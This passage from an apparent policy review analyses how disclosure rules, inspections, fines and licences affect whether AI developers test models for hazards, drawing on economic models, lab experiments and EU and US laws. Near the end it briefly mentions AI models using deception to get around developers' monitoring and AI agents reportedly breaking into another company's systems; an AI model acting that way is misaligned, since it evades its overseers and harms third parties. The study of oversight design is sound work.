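Under secrecy, the overseer in effect lets the developer decide. Herresthal notes that the outcome would be the same if the developer recommended release or refusal without evidence, or if the overseer formally delegated the decision. An overseer should accept secrecy only from a developer that would lose something from a hazardous release. If *D* is 1 or less, the developer wants release whatever it finds. Secrecy then doesn't help, because with a threshold of 0.5 such a developer does not test at all, publicly or privately.

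The developer must also withhold its good results, which would be odd for a company. In the running example, the developer gains a little from each rise in the overseer's confidence, so it would publish any proof of safety. Most silent developers would then be ones with unresolved models, so the overseer would refuse them, and the developer would face the same choice at time 1.69 as under public testing. Herresthal finds the same problem when the developer is unsure of the overseer's threshold and publishes good news as a precaution. Even without these complications, there is a second equilibrium in which the overseer refuses silent developers, and hidden testing then leads to the same outcome as public testing.

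The argument also assumes that finding nothing is bad news, but in a search for a dangerous behaviour, each failed attempt to produce it usually makes the model look a little safer. If finding the behaviour would settle the matter, a developer that cares at all about safety has no reason to stop early, and the overseer cannot gain from secrecy. Many results are less decisive, and Herresthal shows that both sides can again gain from secrecy when evidence builds up gradually and may point in either direction. Near the deadline, a little more evidence could easily push the overseer below its threshold but would be unlikely to change the developer's mind, so a developer testing in public stops.

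An overseer can do better by looking at the developer's records with a known probability after testing has ended than by always or never looking. At a probability of 0.85, the developer with a standard of 0.2 is just willing to test until the deadline. It then releases 680 models on average, 10 of them hazardous, and the value to the overseer is 660, compared with 571 when the overseer always looks and 633 when it never does. For a developer with a standard of 0.1, the best probability is only 0.25. To choose the right probability, the overseer would need to know how much the developer cares about hazardous releases.

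### Why other models disagree about visible testing

In Herresthal's public case, the overseer sees both the tests and their outcomes. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, the overseer, called the receiver, sees how the sender investigates but sees a result only if the sender pays a certifier to prove it. The sender's reward is proportional to the receiver's belief, whatever the product's actual quality. Visible investigation therefore costs the sender money and brings no gain on average, so it chooses not to investigate. If it can investigate in secret, learning is cheap enough and the certifier's fee is moderate, it cannot resist looking for good news to certify, which is why secrecy can help the receiver.

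In the same model, the receiver has a reason to want a fee for certification. If learning is costly and certification is free, then in the only equilibrium the sender learns nothing and has its ignorance certified. With a fee, certification is worth buying only if the sender has something good to show. In an example where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and learning costs 0.4 times the squared distance between the sender's conclusion and the average, the sender investigates only if the fee is between 0.1 and 0.4.

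According to Herresthal's summary, *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) also finds that hidden research benefits the decision maker and harms the researcher. The researcher's preferred action always differs from the decision maker's by a fixed amount. When nobody can see how much research he does, he does more, so that he has more findings to choose from. The decision maker expects this and, by the unravelling argument, infers the findings he leaves out, so she ends up better informed and he pays for research he would rather have avoided.

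A registry that lists trials without their results gives the overseer less information than any of these models of public testing assume. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, report that their earlier paper, *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009), found that such registries cannot solve selective reporting, because a company whose trial went badly can still pass it off as inconclusive. A voluntary database of results works better, because a company with an inconclusive trial can post the result and prove that it isn't hiding a bad one. According to Herresthal's summary of the 2009 paper, combining a compulsory registry with the database achieves full transparency but leads to less research than the database alone.

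Suppose, in the running example, that a free test is conclusive half the time, the threshold is 0.5, and developers can post any result, including an inconclusive one. Without a registry, a developer that posts nothing has either a bad result or no test, and the overseer refuses it. Every developer therefore tests, and 850 of 1,000 models reach the market, 150 of them hazardous. With a registry, a developer can show that it has not tested. Developers therefore skip the test at this threshold, as in the first section, and all 1,000 models reach the market, 300 of them hazardous.

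Two differences between the models explain most of the disagreement. The first is how the overseer treats silence. When it treats silence harshly, as in Henry's model, the developer gains little by hiding results, and the additional testing has almost no downside for the overseer. In Herresthal's model, the overseer gives silent developers the benefit of the doubt, so it has to weigh the additional testing against the results they hide. The second difference is whether the developer has its own reason to want the truth. If it has none and the overseer would permit release without evidence, making testing visible mostly helps the developer avoid testing.

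### Inspections and fines

In the 2018 model, the law requires a company to publish its test results, and an agency enforces this requirement. If the company publishes nothing, the agency inspects the product. If the product is hazardous, the agency has some chance of discovering both the hazard and whether the company already knew about it. The agency fines the company if it knew, but not if it never tested or its test was inconclusive. Dahm and colleagues suggest that litigation, whistle-blowers and journalists can play the same role as the agency.

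In this version of the running example, the test is conclusive half the time and the agency detects a hazard with probability 0.2. If the inspection finds nothing, how much the overseer trusts a silent developer's model depends on whether the overseer thinks developers hide bad results.

| | Developers publish every result | Developers hide bad results |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.70 | 0.54 |
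| Inspection that detects one hazard in five | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Dahm and colleagues call the drop from the left column to the right the scepticism effect. The rise from the top row to the bottom is the confidence effect, which comes from surviving an inspection. It benefits every silent developer, including one with something to hide.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a fine of 5, a developer that conceals a known hazard gets its model released with probability 0.8 and expects to pay 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 in fines. Its expected gain is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so it does better to admit the hazard and forgo release. Any fine above 4 would have this effect.

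A developer that never tested has concealed nothing and pays no fine. The inspection may still find a hazard and prevent the release, but the chance of that is only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the developer can release with probability 0.94, compared with 0.82 if it had tested and published the result. Dahm and colleagues also consider an agency that can detect concealment but not the hazard itself. A developer that hasn't tested can then release for certain. In both cases the developer prefers not to test, which Dahm and colleagues call the disincentive effect.

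The table shows the fine's effect in the main version of the model, for the same test and for one that is conclusive 90% of the time.

| Released per 1,000 at threshold 0.5 (of these, unsafe) | Test conclusive half the time | Test conclusive nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections or fines | 1,000 (300) | 630 (0) |
| Inspections and fines, if developers went on testing | 820 (120) | 724 (24) |
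| Inspections and fines, with developers' actual response | 940 (240) | 940 (240) |

Enforcement still does some good when the test is less reliable, because the inspections themselves catch 60 hazardous models, but it does serious damage when the test is more reliable. The fine has the same drawback as a perfectly enforced duty to disclose. It makes people believe that a silent developer isn't hiding bad results, so developers no longer have to test to escape suspicion.

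Raising the fine further does not bring back testing, because a developer that doesn't test never pays it. A fine of 5 on every developer whose model inspectors found to be hazardous, whether or not the developer knew of the hazard, would restore the incentive to run a free test, much as strict liability can.

### When enforcement leaves some testing in place

Not every developer would give up testing. Under perfect enforcement, Dahm and colleagues find that a company is willing to pay for a sufficiently cheap test only if

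π(*q*) < *q*π(1),

where *q* is the prior probability that the product is safe, π(*q*) is what the company earns at that belief, and π(1) is what it earns when everyone knows the product is safe. In other words, an untested product must earn less than a proven one multiplied by the chance of proving it. The running example meets this condition at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.5, where an untested model earns 1 and the right-hand side is 0.7.

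Dahm and colleagues think drug companies may well meet this condition. They cite estimates by Grabowski and colleagues (2002) that the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52 per cent of the value of all new drugs, which suggests that the market pays disproportionately for quality.

Fines can reduce testing even when they are too small to stop concealment. Suppose that a developer's reward is proportional to the overseer's belief, the test is conclusive half the time, and the detection chance is 0.2. Without inspections or fines, the developer would pay up to 0.16 for the test, because the overseer suspects any silent developer of hiding a bad result, even one that hasn't tested. With a fine of 1, it would still hide bad results but would pay only up to 0.11, partly because it expects to be fined and partly because inspections make the overseer less suspicious of silence. With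 a fine of 3, it would publish everything it found, so it would pay nothing for the test. Dahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of information.

Inspection can discourage testing through the confidence effect alone. Suppose the overseer's threshold for accepting a model is 0.72, just above the prior, and developers that hide hazards face a fine of 5. If inspections detect one hazard in twenty, passing one raises the overseer's belief only to 0.71, so the overseer refuses untested models and developers have to test. If inspections detect one hazard in five, the belief rises to 0.74, so the overseer accepts untested models and developers stop testing. Inspections still miss four in five hazards, and developers are no longer looking for them.

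This effect also means that a higher chance of detection can require a larger fine, whereas in ordinary law enforcement it allows a smaller one. Buyers trust a product more if it has survived a stricter inspection, so concealment that goes undetected becomes more profitable. In one example from the paper, a company's profit is the cube of the buyers' belief, and the prior and the chance of a conclusive test are both 0.2. The fine needed to guarantee honest reporting rises from 0.037 to 0.043 when the chance of detection increases from 0.5 to 0.8.

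### Why the largest fine may not be best

Dahm and colleagues construct an example in which it is a mistake to combine rare inspections with the largest possible fine. Economists since Becker (1968) have often recommended this combination because inspections cost money and fines cost little. In the example, a company sells to two customers, each of whom gains 500 from a good product and brings the company a profit of 500. The product is good with probability 0.4. If it is harmful, it costs one customer 900 and the other 1,400, so the first will buy when the chance that it is good is at least 0.44, and the second when it is at least 0.64. The company has a free test that is conclusive with probability 0.6. The agency pays 450 times the probability of detection.

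The same policy applies in a second market, where another company sells to one customer who buys if the chance of a good product is at least 0.51. That company earns slightly more per sale, so making it honest requires a slightly larger fine. The table compares several policies by total welfare, which is profits plus customers' benefits, minus harm and the cost of inspection.

| Detection chance | Fine | What the companies do | Welfare in the first market | Welfare in both markets |
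|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Both test and hide bad results | 480 | 1,202 |
| 0.09 | 5,000 or more | Both test and publish everything | 439 | 1,161 |
| 0.34 | 990 | Both test; the second hides bad results | 505 | 1,227 |
| 0.36 | 1,000 | The first tests and publishes; the second does not test | about 493 | 933 |
| 0.63 | 300 | Neither tests | 451 | 1,208 |

A huge fine with rare inspections makes both companies honest, but it produces less overall benefit than leaving them alone. The customers already bought only with proof of quality, so they gain nothing from seeing the bad results, and the inspections still cost money. With a fine of 990 and more frequent inspections, the first company's less vulnerable customer is willing to buy when a test is inconclusive and the inspection finds nothing, and this brings more benefit than it costs.

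Under that policy, the second company still hides its bad results. Raising the fine by 10 and the detection chance by 0.02 would make hiding them unprofitable, but it would also reassure that company's customer enough to buy without proof. The company would then have no reason to test, the customer would buy many harmful products, and total welfare would fall by almost a quarter, even if the additional inspections were free.

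Like Polinsky and Shavell's examples, this one shows only that the effect is possible. A small change in the numbers could reverse the ranking, and Dahm and colleagues say that enforcing disclosure often made society better off in the examples they explored. Still, the example is a reason to be careful about applying a single level of enforcement to companies with very different incentives, because a fine that leads one developer to disclose honestly may lead another to stop testing.

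### What an overseer gains if it can commit

Developers can avoid testing because they know the overseer will release an untested model if it seems safe enough. If the overseer could commit to refusing every untested model, and had a registry showing which developers had tested, developers would keep testing. The outcome would move from the last row to the middle row in the table of releases under inspections and fines. With the more reliable test, hazardous releases would fall from 240 to 24, and the value to the overseer would rise from 460 to 676.

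An overseer can also commit to a test of its own. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) studies an overseer that can run only a coarse test, such as a pass/fail check, and announces how the test works before the developer decides whether to disclose its evidence. Lichtig and Mass find that the overseer should make the pass mark partly unpredictable.

Suppose the overseer puts a silent developer's model at 0.7 if it passes the check and at 0.3 if it fails. A developer has evidence that would put its model at 0.6 if disclosed. If the developer knows the pass mark is 0.5, it expects to pass and stays silent, because 0.7 is better than 0.6. Now suppose the overseer draws the pass mark at random, so that this model passes with probability *p*. Silence is then worth 0.3 + 0.4*p* on average, and the developer discloses if *p* is 0.75 or less, meaning the chance of failing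 is at least one in four. This assumes the overseer's two beliefs after silence stay fixed, but in the full model they also adjust.

The randomness makes the check less accurate, which matters when the developer has no evidence to disclose. Lichtig and Mass show that the best test uses as little randomness as possible. Under that test, weak models always fail, strong models always pass, and those in between pass with a probability just low enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Their real-world example of uncertain standards is the US Federal Reserve's stress tests of banks, which use confidential models.

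If the overseer can also commit to how it will respond, it should reward disclosure and penalise silence. Suppose the developer holds evidence with probability 0.5 and the overseer still treats silent developers as 0.7 after a pass and 0.3 after a fail. By Lichtig and Mass's formula, the overseer should treat a developer that discloses evidence of 0.55 as though it had shown 0.6. With this reward, the model can pass the check up to 75 per cent of the time before its developer prefers silence, compared with 62.5 per cent without it, so the overseer needs less randomness. The overseer also treats silent developers somewhat worse than the evidence warrants. The earlier theorem by Hart, Kremer and Perry implies that such commitments do not help an overseer without a test of its own.

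In this model, chance decides whether the developer has evidence, so the model does not directly show that such rewards lead to more testing. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, let the developer choose how to investigate. The developer starts with private knowledge of its AI model, and the overseer commits in advance to a procedure. In general, the best procedure can be very complicated. The developer reports what it knows, and the overseer recommends an investigation. The developer then investigates and reports what evidence it obtained, and the overseer chooses which piece of that evidence to see before deciding.

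Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the overseer can skip the negotiation over evidence if the evidence is "normal". This means that the developer always has one item, such as a complete record of its results, that proves as much as everything it holds. The overseer can then always ask for the fullest evidence, whatever either side wants and however likely the model is to be safe. The condition can fail if a developer can show either of two results but not both. The overseer may then have to choose at random which one to request, so that the developer cannot prepare for the choice. Even when the evidence is normal, the right response to each piece of it still depends on the two sides' interests.

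*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI regulation scheme that rewards developers for evidence. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in an evaluation. Suppose the fee is 1 and the licence is worth 3 after a pass and nothing after a fail. The licence has an expected value of 2.85 for a safe model that passes 95 per cent of the time, and 0.6 for a hazardous one that passes 20 per cent of the time. Because 0.6 is less than the fee, a developer that knows its model is hazardous will not apply.

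Singh and colleagues prove that if a developer can make a compliant system by switching at random between non-compliant ones, a regulator cannot design licences that keep out every non-compliant developer and no others. Checklists often allow such switching. Suppose a system's error rate must be no more than 10 per cent for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 4 and 14 per cent, and another has 14 and 4. Each breaks the rule, but a service that sends every query to one of them at random has an error rate of 9 per cent for both groups. If the regulator tightens the licences to exclude such mixtures, it also shuts out some compliant developers.

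The scheme assumes that developers know whether their systems are safe. In the running example they do not, and a developer that had not tested its model would still apply for a licence, since its expected return of about 2.18 is well above the fee. But it would do better to test privately first, because a test that settled whether the model was safe would let it avoid paying the fee for a hazardous one, saving 0.12 on average. Unlike a fine for concealment, the licence therefore gives the developer a reason to test.

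## Do people and firms behave as the models predict?

The results so far assume that the overseer correctly estimates how likely a silent developer is to hold a bad result, and lowers its opinion of the model by the right amount. Economists have used laboratory games, where the experimenter knows what each player saw, to test whether people do this. They have also studied what happened in real markets when disclosure became compulsory.

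### What people conclude from silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

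Withholding bad news makes sense when the receiver is lenient. The senders judged the receivers correctly, so their silence was probably not a mistake that experience would correct.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann likewise report that unravelling is generally incomplete in experiments in this literature, and that senders with the worst information are not the only ones who conceal it. One explanation they discuss is that people think only a limited number of steps ahead, which economists describe with "level-k" models.

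In the graded evaluation from the first section, the possible results are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the overseer knows the developer has one of them. If the overseer does not think about the developer's motives, its estimate stays at 0.7 after silence. If it thinks one step ahead, it lowers the estimate to 0.5, and only if it thinks a step further does it reach 0.4. If most people stop after one step, the developer with the worst result still gains 0.1 by hiding it.

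Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether this leniency persists when the game changes. Adding consultation or a context to the game made little difference to what receivers believed about undisclosed information. Senders also contributed to the failure of unravelling, because those with middling information would have earned more by disclosing it more often, given how receivers behaved.

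An AI model can have many hazards, so an overseer may see results for some and nothing about others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment on a similar problem, in which senders have either one or two attributes to disclose. With two attributes, senders disclosed more of their bad news. They expected receivers to be more suspicious about missing information, particularly if they disclosed one attribute and withheld the other. But receivers did not become more suspicious. Senders disclosed more because they overestimated receivers' suspicion, and they might disclose less if they learned how receivers really behave.

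### Hiding evidence and picking the best of it

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares silence with cherry-picking in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender learns its colour and sees some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls are As and 10 per cent are Ds, and in a yellow urn these proportions are reversed. The sender can show the receiver some of the drawn balls but cannot change the letters. The receiver then guesses the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more when the guess is higher, and receivers do better on average when it is more accurate.

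Some senders could show only one ball, and others could show three. Each sender had either exactly that many balls, ten, or fifty. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had and how many the sender could show. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners.

If the sender has a single ball and shows an A, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and receivers guessed 0.82 on average. A sender with fifty balls has at least one A more than 99 per cent of the time even if the urn is yellow, so if every such sender showed the best ball available, an A would leave the probability at almost exactly 0.5. Receivers lowered their average guess to 0.64, so they understood that the sender had chosen the ball, but they did not adjust enough. A developer that runs an erratic evaluation fifty times and publishes the best run would benefit from the same mistake.

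Some of that gap between 0.64 and 0.5 was justified, because a few senders with yellow urns chose not to show an A. To allow for this, Farina and colleagues compare each guess with the best one a receiver could have made given how senders actually behaved. The table gives the average error in percentage points, where a positive number means receivers were too optimistic.

| What the receiver saw | Sender could show one ball | Sender could show three balls |
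|---|---|---|
| Every ball the sender had | 5.0 | −3.3 |
| No balls, when the sender could have shown them all | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| One or three balls chosen from ten | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| One or three balls chosen from fifty | 10.1 | 11.3 |

The two smallest errors, −3.3 and 4.7, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Receivers were fairly accurate when they could see all the evidence, and they made errors of roughly similar size in response to silence and to selected balls. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. Senders who could show everything disclosed only about two-thirds of their balls, while those with ten or fifty to choose from almost always showed as many as the rules allowed.

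Receivers made these mistakes even though, after every round, they learned the colour of the urn and saw all the balls the sender had drawn. The figures come from the last 15 rounds, after plenty of practice. An overseer that never finds out what a silent developer knew has much less opportunity to learn, and it may also not know how many tests the developer ran. But the receivers were students playing for about $30 each, and a professional regulator might do better.

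### Senders who would rather not mislead

Most senders behaved much as the theory predicts, but a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", gave up money to avoid misleading receivers. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, and often showed their worst when it was yellow. These senders made up between 9 and 18 per cent of all senders in the three versions for which the paper gives a figure. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, the deception-averse ones earned 51 points a round on average, compared with 65 for those who behaved as the theory predicts.

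Deception-averse senders complicate the case for compulsory disclosure, because the rule stops them from withholding a good ball that would give the wrong impression, as well as stopping other senders from hiding bad balls. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for senders with a single ball, and used the correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's true colour to measure how much receivers learned. The correlation was 0.32 without the rule. Under the rule, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept responding as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the evidence correctly on average.

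The rule would have even less effect when senders have ten or fifty balls, since they already show as many as they're allowed to. Allowing them to show more helps only if they don't have too many to choose from. With ten balls, raising the limit from one to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, although that difference could be due to chance.

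An AI developer has less room for this kind of scruple because, unlike these senders, who knew the colour of the urn regardless of which balls were drawn, it usually has to rely on its tests to find out whether its model is safe.

### What happened when disclosure became compulsory

If buyers always assumed the worst about unlabelled products, a compulsory label would confirm their opinion of the worst product and improve their opinion of the rest. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) summarises two studies that found otherwise. Mathios (2000) found that sales of high-fat salad dressings fell sharply after a US law required standard nutrition labels on food. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after restaurants in Los Angeles County had to start displaying hygiene grades in the late 1990s, customers became more responsive to hygiene and significantly fewer people went to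 hospital with food-borne illnesses.

Before these rules, then, many buyers did not know what they were getting. But this does not prove that they naively failed to treat a firm's silence as a bad sign. Hotz and Xiao offer another explanation, in which buyers reason perfectly and even firms with good products prefer not to disclose their quality.

In their model, two firms sell slightly different products, and buyers differ in how much they care about quality. If both firms reveal that their products are good, more buyers regard them as close substitutes and choose on price. The firms then have to cut their prices, and both may earn less than if they had kept quiet. A firm with a bad product also loses by revealing it, because some customers stop buying. Firms may therefore stay silent whether their products are good or bad, in which case buyers can't infer quality from silence and are right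 not to assume the worst. A compulsory label would still change what buyers choose.

The field studies show that unravelling failed, but the laboratory experiments give clearer evidence of why. The experiments involved no price competition that could explain non-disclosure, and the experimenters could compare each receiver's guess with the best possible one.

Industries have also spent money fighting disclosure rules. Hotz and Xiao report that lobbying by US car dealers in 1976 led to the end of federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars. The National Restaurant Association opposed the Los Angeles grades in 1998, and hospitals opposed a 2000 proposal to make them report fatal and other serious medical errors.

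The car dealers and restaurants that opposed these rules could not avoid bad results by staying ignorant, because the used-car rules required inspections as well as disclosure and public inspectors graded the restaurants. Their opposition therefore does not contradict the running example, where a developer facing a threshold of 0.5 prefers a duty to disclose because it can then skip the test without arousing suspicion. The opposition also suggests that firms did not expect customers to punish silence very severely. If customers had already assumed the worst about silent firms, even the worst firms would have had no sales to lose by disclosing.

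A disclosure rule can also change what there is to disclose. Farina and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and co-authors (2003), which found that report cards on heart surgery led hospitals and surgeons to avoid high-risk patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients got worse as a result. The providers kept collecting their results and did not hide them, but they chose patients who were more likely to do well, much as a developer might choose an easy test.

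### Clinical trials and weak enforcement

Drug companies are legally required to publish results, but the penalties for not doing so have been weak. Dahm and colleagues trace the US rule partly to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the dangers before the withdrawal. Dahm and colleagues describe a similar failure by Ford and the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, which did not tell the public that Ford Explorers could roll over when a tyre burst.

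Congress passed the trial-reporting law in 2007. According to the AllTrials campaign, the law requires companies to post results on a public website within a year of completing a trial with at least one site in the United States. The regulator can fine them up to $10,000 a day, but AllTrials said the regulator rarely did. Dahm and colleagues also cite several researchers who consider the fines too small.

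This law therefore provides little evidence of how companies respond to a strictly enforced duty. The theory predicts that a duty will discourage testing because the public can safely assume that a silent company has no result. If companies can ignore the duty with little penalty, the public has no reason to assume this, and the situation is closer to voluntary disclosure. Also, a company that wants approval for a new drug has to run trials whether or not it must publish them, like the developer facing a threshold of 0.8. The prediction applies better to drugs already on the market, because a company can keep selling them without further studies.

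### Choosing not to find out

In the urn experiment, the experimenters decided how many balls each sender had, so nobody could choose to remain ignorant. Grossman and van der Weele gave people that choice in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013). Participants made a decision that affected someone else's payoff, and could find out beforehand how it would do so. Many did not find out before deciding but were willing to afterwards, and some would pay to remain ignorant.

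These people avoided the information when it might have made them feel obliged to give something up, but looked once it could no longer affect their decision, which suggests that they were not simply uninterested. Grossman and van der Weele explain this by self-image. People want to think of themselves as decent, and ignorance gives them an excuse for acting selfishly. Someone with this motive may avoid a test even if no overseer is watching, whereas the developer in the earlier models avoids testing because of how the overseer will respond. The experiment makes deliberate ignorance more plausible, but its subjects were individuals, not companies, and it did not test whether a duty to disclose makes ignorance more common.

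To show that a duty to disclose reduces testing, a study would have to compare how much firms tested before and after the duty took effect, ideally alongside similar firms that it did not cover. None of the studies above does this. The food and restaurant studies measured how buyers responded to information that the rules required firms to disclose. The food labelling law was in effect also a duty to test, because a company has to find out a product's fat content before it can print it on the label.

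Matthews and Postlewaite predict that a seller who can test for free will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory. Evidence that an industry does little testing would therefore not be enough to settle whether firms behave as the model predicts. If sellers rarely test when they have no duty to disclose, there must be another reason. The tests may be expensive, or customers may be so trusting that an untested product sells nearly as well as a proven one.

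### What changes when the overseer is too trusting

The models' assumption that fails most clearly is that the overseer is sceptical. In the laboratory, senders mostly behaved as predicted, while receivers became more sceptical, but not by enough. A trusting overseer permits more hazardous releases than a sceptical one, gives developers less reason to test, and gains more from compulsory disclosure.

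Suppose a developer has a free test that works 70 per cent of the time, the threshold for release is 0.5, and disclosure is voluntary. A sceptical overseer gives a silent developer's model a 0.41 probability of being safe and refuses release. If the overseer is ten percentage points too optimistic, about as much as the students were after silence, it puts that probability at 0.51 and permits release. All 1,000 models then reach the market, including 210 that their developers have found to be hazardous and another 90 hazardous models for which the test gave no result.

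The table compares the two overseers with a third that can fully enforce a duty to publish. As before, the overseer gains 1 from each safe release and loses 1 from each hazardous one.

| Rule and overseer | Belief after silence | Released per 1,000 (of these, unsafe) | Value to overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, sceptical overseer | 0.41 | 490 (0) | 490 |
| Voluntary disclosure, overseer too trusting by ten points | 0.51 | 1,000 (300) | 400 |
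| Duty to publish, developers continue testing | 0.70 | 790 (90) | 610 |
| Duty to publish, developers stop testing | 0.70 | 1,000 (300) | 400 |

Introducing a duty to disclose is risky for a sceptical overseer, which gains 120 if developers continue testing and loses 90 if they stop. A trusting overseer gains 210 if they continue and loses nothing if they stop, because it was already releasing every model. The main theoretical argument against the duty, that it removes the pressure suspicion puts on developers to test, is much weaker if overseers were never very suspicious. But a developer that cares only about release would still stop testing, so the duty would help the trusting overseer only if something else kept developers testing.

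Trust also makes testing less valuable to the developer. Suppose the developer's reward is proportional to the overseer's belief that its model is safe, and it has a test that works nine times in ten. If the overseer expects developers to test and is suitably suspicious of silence, the test is worth 0.51 to the developer. If the overseer infers nothing from silence, the test is worth only 0.19, because a developer that skips it gets 0.7 and one that tests and hides bad news gets 0.89 on average. Such an overseer also overestimates the safety of tested models, giving them an average probability of 0.89 of being safe when only 70 per cent are.

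At a threshold of 0.8, trusting silence too much is less dangerous, because even an overseer that draws no conclusion from silence stays at 0.7 and refuses release. Trusting published evidence too much can still do serious harm. In Escudé's model, a sceptical overseer with this threshold refuses a certificate for a probability of at least 0.75, because it takes the certificate to mean exactly 0.75. An overseer that overestimates by ten points would read the same certificate as 0.85 and permit release. Developers would then release 933 of every 1,000 models, 233 of them hazardous. Each hazardous release subtracts 4 from the overseer's total value, which would come to −233, so the overseer would have done better to ignore the certificates and refuse every model.

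## Must AI developers test for hazards, or only report what they find?

The European Union legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them. US state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report certain events, and largely let them choose which tests to run. This difference matters because a duty to disclose can lead a developer to test less unless it has another reason to test.

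| Rule | What it requires | Has a developer that never looked broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it, summarising risk assessments, reporting incidents | Yes, if its framework promised the test; otherwise unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
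| Illinois' SB 315 | Reporting incidents, among other duties | Not the incident duty |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | It has broken no law |

### The European duty to test

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer that doesn't evaluate such a model therefore breaks the Act, even if an evaluation would have found no hazards.

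The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Under the Act's timetable, from 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, under which it gives the AI Office a written framework for managing risk. The Code requires signatories to estimate systemic risks and model how they could lead to harm. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. A developer therefore cannot lawfully skip testing altogether, but it has some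 freedom to choose a test that its model will probably pass. A minimum standard of the kind DeMarzo and colleagues propose would limit that freedom, if the regulator knew what makes a good test.

### The American duties to publish

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the citation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The law requires large developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise the risk assessments they carried out under that framework. They must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

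The legislature's stated concern was reporting. In the law's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, it said that not every developer's reporting is "consistent and sufficient" and called for mandatory, standardised reports.

The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promised to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and then did not, could be fined. A developer whose framework never mentioned the test faces less risk of a fine, because the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but does not specify which tests to run. This gives developers a reason to promise only what they are sure they will do. What counts as a violation also remains legally unclear, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues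 (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that has never examined a hazard can comply by saying nothing about it.

The size of the fine also matters. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break laws that require it to disclose its training data, because disclosure could expose it to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law. Similarly, a developer with a bad hazard result might risk a $1 million fine rather than lose a release worth far more, although if caught it could also lose customers and goodwill.

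New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Reporting what went wrong

The three state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories of incident apply only once someone has been harmed. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially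 higher risk of catastrophe.

The definition is so narrow that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report when its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an event involved deception or shows a higher risk without investigating it. The law thus makes the duty to report depend on facts that a report should help establish.

The reporting deadlines also reward a developer for not looking closely. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer that notices something odd but doesn't investigate may never trigger either deadline. If it does report, it has to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

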